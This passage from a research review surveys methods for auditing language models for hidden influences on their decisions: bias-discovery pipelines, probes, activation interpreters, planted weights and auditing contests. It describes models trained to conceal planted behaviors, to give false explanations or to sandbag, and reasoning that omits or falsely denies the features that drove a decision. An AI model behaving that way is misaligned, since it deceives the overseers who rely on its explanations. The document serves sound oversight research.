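and reports it and all the smaller ones. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies this idea to automated searches in which one model proposes hypotheses about another, for example that an image generator draws mostly right-handed people. It also describes search methods that perform no statistical test and return hypotheses based on raw rates or an agent's judgment.

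The auditor can also retest the 18 candidates on new answers, which takes little work because there are only 18 numbers to test. At the 5% level, about 6.4 of the eight real ones and 0.5 of the ten false ones will pass again. The answers need to be new because all 18 would pass again on the original ones.

### Having a model propose the features

A script can't list features such as a formal tone or whether the customer's figure is above the listing price. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model propose such features and tested them automatically. They looked for features that changed a model's decisions about job applicants, loans or university admissions but the model didn't cite in its reasoning.

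1. Sort the cases into ten groups of similar ones and show three from each group to a language model, which suggests features that might affect the decision. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. For each feature, write two versions of a case, one that strengthens the feature and one that weakens or removes it. Another model rejects features whose edits change too much else.
3. Drop features that the target model already cites in more than 30% of its reasoning on the original cases.
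4. Run both versions and count the pairs in which the decision flips. If the feature has no effect, flips in each direction should be equally common.
5. Drop features that the model cites in more than 30% of the flipped pairs, and report the rest if the imbalance between the two directions is significant.

Several of these steps limit false positives. The model suggests features from only 30 cases, while each test can draw on 766 to 2,500. The check on the edits removed 42% of the candidate features. Arcuschin and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction. They also looked at the results after every batch, which would have given useless features extra chances to pass, so they required much stronger evidence in the early batches.

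They tested seven models from 2025. In hiring, five of the seven favoured female candidates without citing gender. Earlier researchers had found that bias by hand, but the pipeline also found new ones. QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was 4 percentage points higher for applicants whose résumés showed stronger Spanish, although the job description didn't mention any language. Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.4 percentage points higher when the application was formally written. Five repeats of one search with different random seeds all found a gender bias, and four found a preference for proficient English.

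One published result shows how noisy such a search is. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, with a p-value of about one in a million over 2,500 pairs. Those figures imply that the decision differed within roughly 350 pairs, favouring the minority-religion applicant in about 220 and the other applicant in about 130. If chance differences are equally common in both directions, religion explains only about 90 of the 350, so a single pair with different decisions is weak evidence that religion had an effect.

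This also makes the disclosure test's 30% cut-off more lenient than it looks. If Claude had cited religion in all 90 of those flips and in no others, its rate would have been 26%, and the pipeline would still have classified the bias as unmentioned. The actual rate was 12.4%, or about 43 flips, so Claude didn't mention religion in at least half of the flips that religion explains, and the finding holds.

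In another respect, the disclosure test is too strict for an auditor of hidden reference points. It counts a statement that religion was "not a factor" as a mention. So if a model's reasoning contained a false denial that it had used the neighbour's figure, the pipeline would drop that figure from its results.

For open-ended tasks, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision with other measurements. For valuations, an auditor could measure the difference between the two estimates and use paired edits that change a number's value instead of adding or removing it. The search still covers only what the proposing model suggests, which might never include a street number.

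*BiasScope* (2026) instead looks for possible biases in a model's mistakes. It collects cases that a language model judged wrongly, has the model explain its errors at greater length, and asks a second model to extract possible biases from the explanations. An auditor with logs could similarly show a model the valuations that the regression predicted worst and ask it to suggest unlisted reference points. The auditor would then need to test those suggestions on other logs.

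### Reading numbers out of internal states

A probe is a small statistical model, often a linear regression, that predicts a known quantity from a language model's activations. An auditor could run 2,000 house descriptions with different street numbers and train a probe to predict the street number from the activations just before the valuation. If the probe succeeded, the street number would still be available to the language model at that point, but the model might not be using it. The auditor also has to choose what the probe predicts, so a probe can't find a reference point that nobody has thought of.

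A trained interpreter avoids that limit because it can answer open questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In its main example, the target model had learned to help a user guess the word "tree" without writing it. Given the target's activations, the interpreter revealed the word and the goal of the game. An auditor might ask such an interpreter which quantity a valuation model is comparing the house with.

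The answers are often vague or invented. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced both problems with better training data, activations from several layers and a stronger input signal, but report that their interpreters still hallucinate frequently. Asking repeatedly improved accuracy on a secret-word task, where a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

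An interpreter may also reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, a model given only the text did at least as well as the interpreters. So if an interpreter answers "$600,000" when the prompt contains the neighbour's $600,000, the auditor has learned almost nothing. A number that isn't in the prompt, like the intermediate 0.8 in the cosine problem, would be more informative. The auditor should ask a model that sees only the prompt the same question, then change the suspected source of the number and check whether the estimate moves.

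### Planting a known dependence

Researchers can test a method by training a known dependence into a model and checking whether the method recovers it. Arcuschin and colleagues ran a simpler test by putting biases in the instructions for Gemma 3 27B. In 40 cases, the instructions told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and their pipeline found 34 of these biases, always with the right direction. In another 40, the model stated the bias, and the pipeline correctly reported none of them. Every case contained a bias, so the test doesn't measure how often the pipeline flags a feature that has no effect.

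Plunkett and colleagues planted numerical weights in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the better option had the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained both models on 50 choices per character and left the weights out of the training data.

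Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers recovered its weights with a logistic regression:

ln[p(A)/p(B)] = Σ w(i)·[a(i) − b(i)]

Here p(A) is the probability of choosing option A, and a(i) and b(i) are the two options' values on attribute i. As an earlier section reported, the recovered weights came close to the planted ones. The remaining difference could come from the models having learned the planted weights imperfectly or from the small number of choices.

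In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models couldn't see their choices, and they couldn't guess the weights from common sense because the weights were random. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also asked about 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained into the models. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and those recovered from choices.

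| Weights and stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, reports from the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Natural, before practice at reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Natural, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The reports are therefore useful for ranking candidates but too weak to rule one out. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected, since training on the choices may also have taught them to describe those choices. The models also reported on five named attributes, which is easier than naming an influence that nobody has mentioned.

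### What auditing contests have found

In an auditing contest, one group hides a behavior in a model, and another group or an AI agent tries to find it with a limited set of tools. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, come closest to planting a dependence on numbers. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, some of them numerical. Each model followed a rule based on one to four of the fields, such as approving only if a risk score was above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain it.

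An AI auditor received ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and wrote the rule it inferred. A second model used that rule to predict new decisions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with 90% margins of error of about 2 percentage points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
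| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The model's own explanation was the most useful addition to the ten decisions when it was correct. Otherwise, relevance patching, a relative of attribution patching, helped most. Relevance patching was even better at finding which fields mattered. In models not trained to explain themselves, it scored 78 on a 0-to-100 scale that penalizes both missed and wrongly named fields, compared with 62 for the ten decisions alone.

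The other internal tools added little, because most of them picked up what was in the prompt rather than what affected the decision. One tool converts intermediate activations into words. Which field it was scoring explained 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether that field was part of the rule explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the corresponding figures were 3% and 56%. An auditor looking for reference points should therefore prefer tools that measure a number's effect on the output over tools that only detect its presence.

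Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained every model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which also used only text and had another model write many opening passages for the target to continue. Tools that used the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess.

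A run counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right, so false accusations carried no penalty, and some tools made them more likely. When the researchers changed the models' activations to make their answers more honest, the answers often included confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

Contests between human teams have had mixed results. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams found the planted objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team relying mainly on text had to identify models that hid their abilities, and it wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

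None of these contests planted a number in the context to shift a numerical estimate. The 14 behaviors in *AuditBench* don't include this effect. The models in *Pando* respond to numbers but answer only yes or no, and Plunkett and colleagues' models choose between two options. So no one has yet measured how well any of these methods would find a hidden reference point behind a valuation.

### Are planted dependences easier to find?

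Planting may leave traces that are absent from dependences the model learned naturally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested 33 models with planted facts or behaviors. The researchers ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and subtracted their activations. The activation differences on the first few tokens often revealed what the extra training had been about. An AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

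The objection therefore holds for tools that compare a model before and after planting. An auditor of an ordinary model usually has no earlier version that lacks only the suspected dependence. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes kept the model from fully learning the planted behavior.

Planting can also make a dependence harder to find. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. The types differed in how the researchers had planted the behavior and trained the model to conceal it. Models have probably not been trained to conceal most natural reference points.

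In Plunkett and colleagues' table, the correlations for self-reports were 0.08 to 0.10 lower for natural weights than for planted ones before the models practiced reporting, and 0.03 to 0.05 lower afterwards. The gap in self-knowledge may be larger than these differences, because the models could partly guess natural weights from common sense, which raises those correlations.

A contest to find numerical reference points could use 20 copies of one model, all trained on ordinary conversations mixed with house valuations. Every valuation prompt would include an old insurance value. In ten copies, raising that value by $100,000 would raise the valuation by $30,000, and in the other ten it would have no effect. The organizers would first change the value themselves to confirm that the models had learned this. Auditors who didn't know which copies were which would then report the reference points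 they found and the size of each effect. The organizers would count how many of the ten planted effects the auditors found and how often they wrongly reported an effect of the insurance value in the other ten copies. They would also check how close the estimates came to the true effect of 30 cents per dollar.

The same auditors could also search an unmodified model with a known natural dependence. Claude Haiku 4.5's T-shirt prices are a good candidate, because Cohen and Hage-Youssef have measured how strongly they respond to a suggested price. If a method found the insurance value but missed the suggested price, its success on the planted models would be poor evidence that it can find natural dependences.
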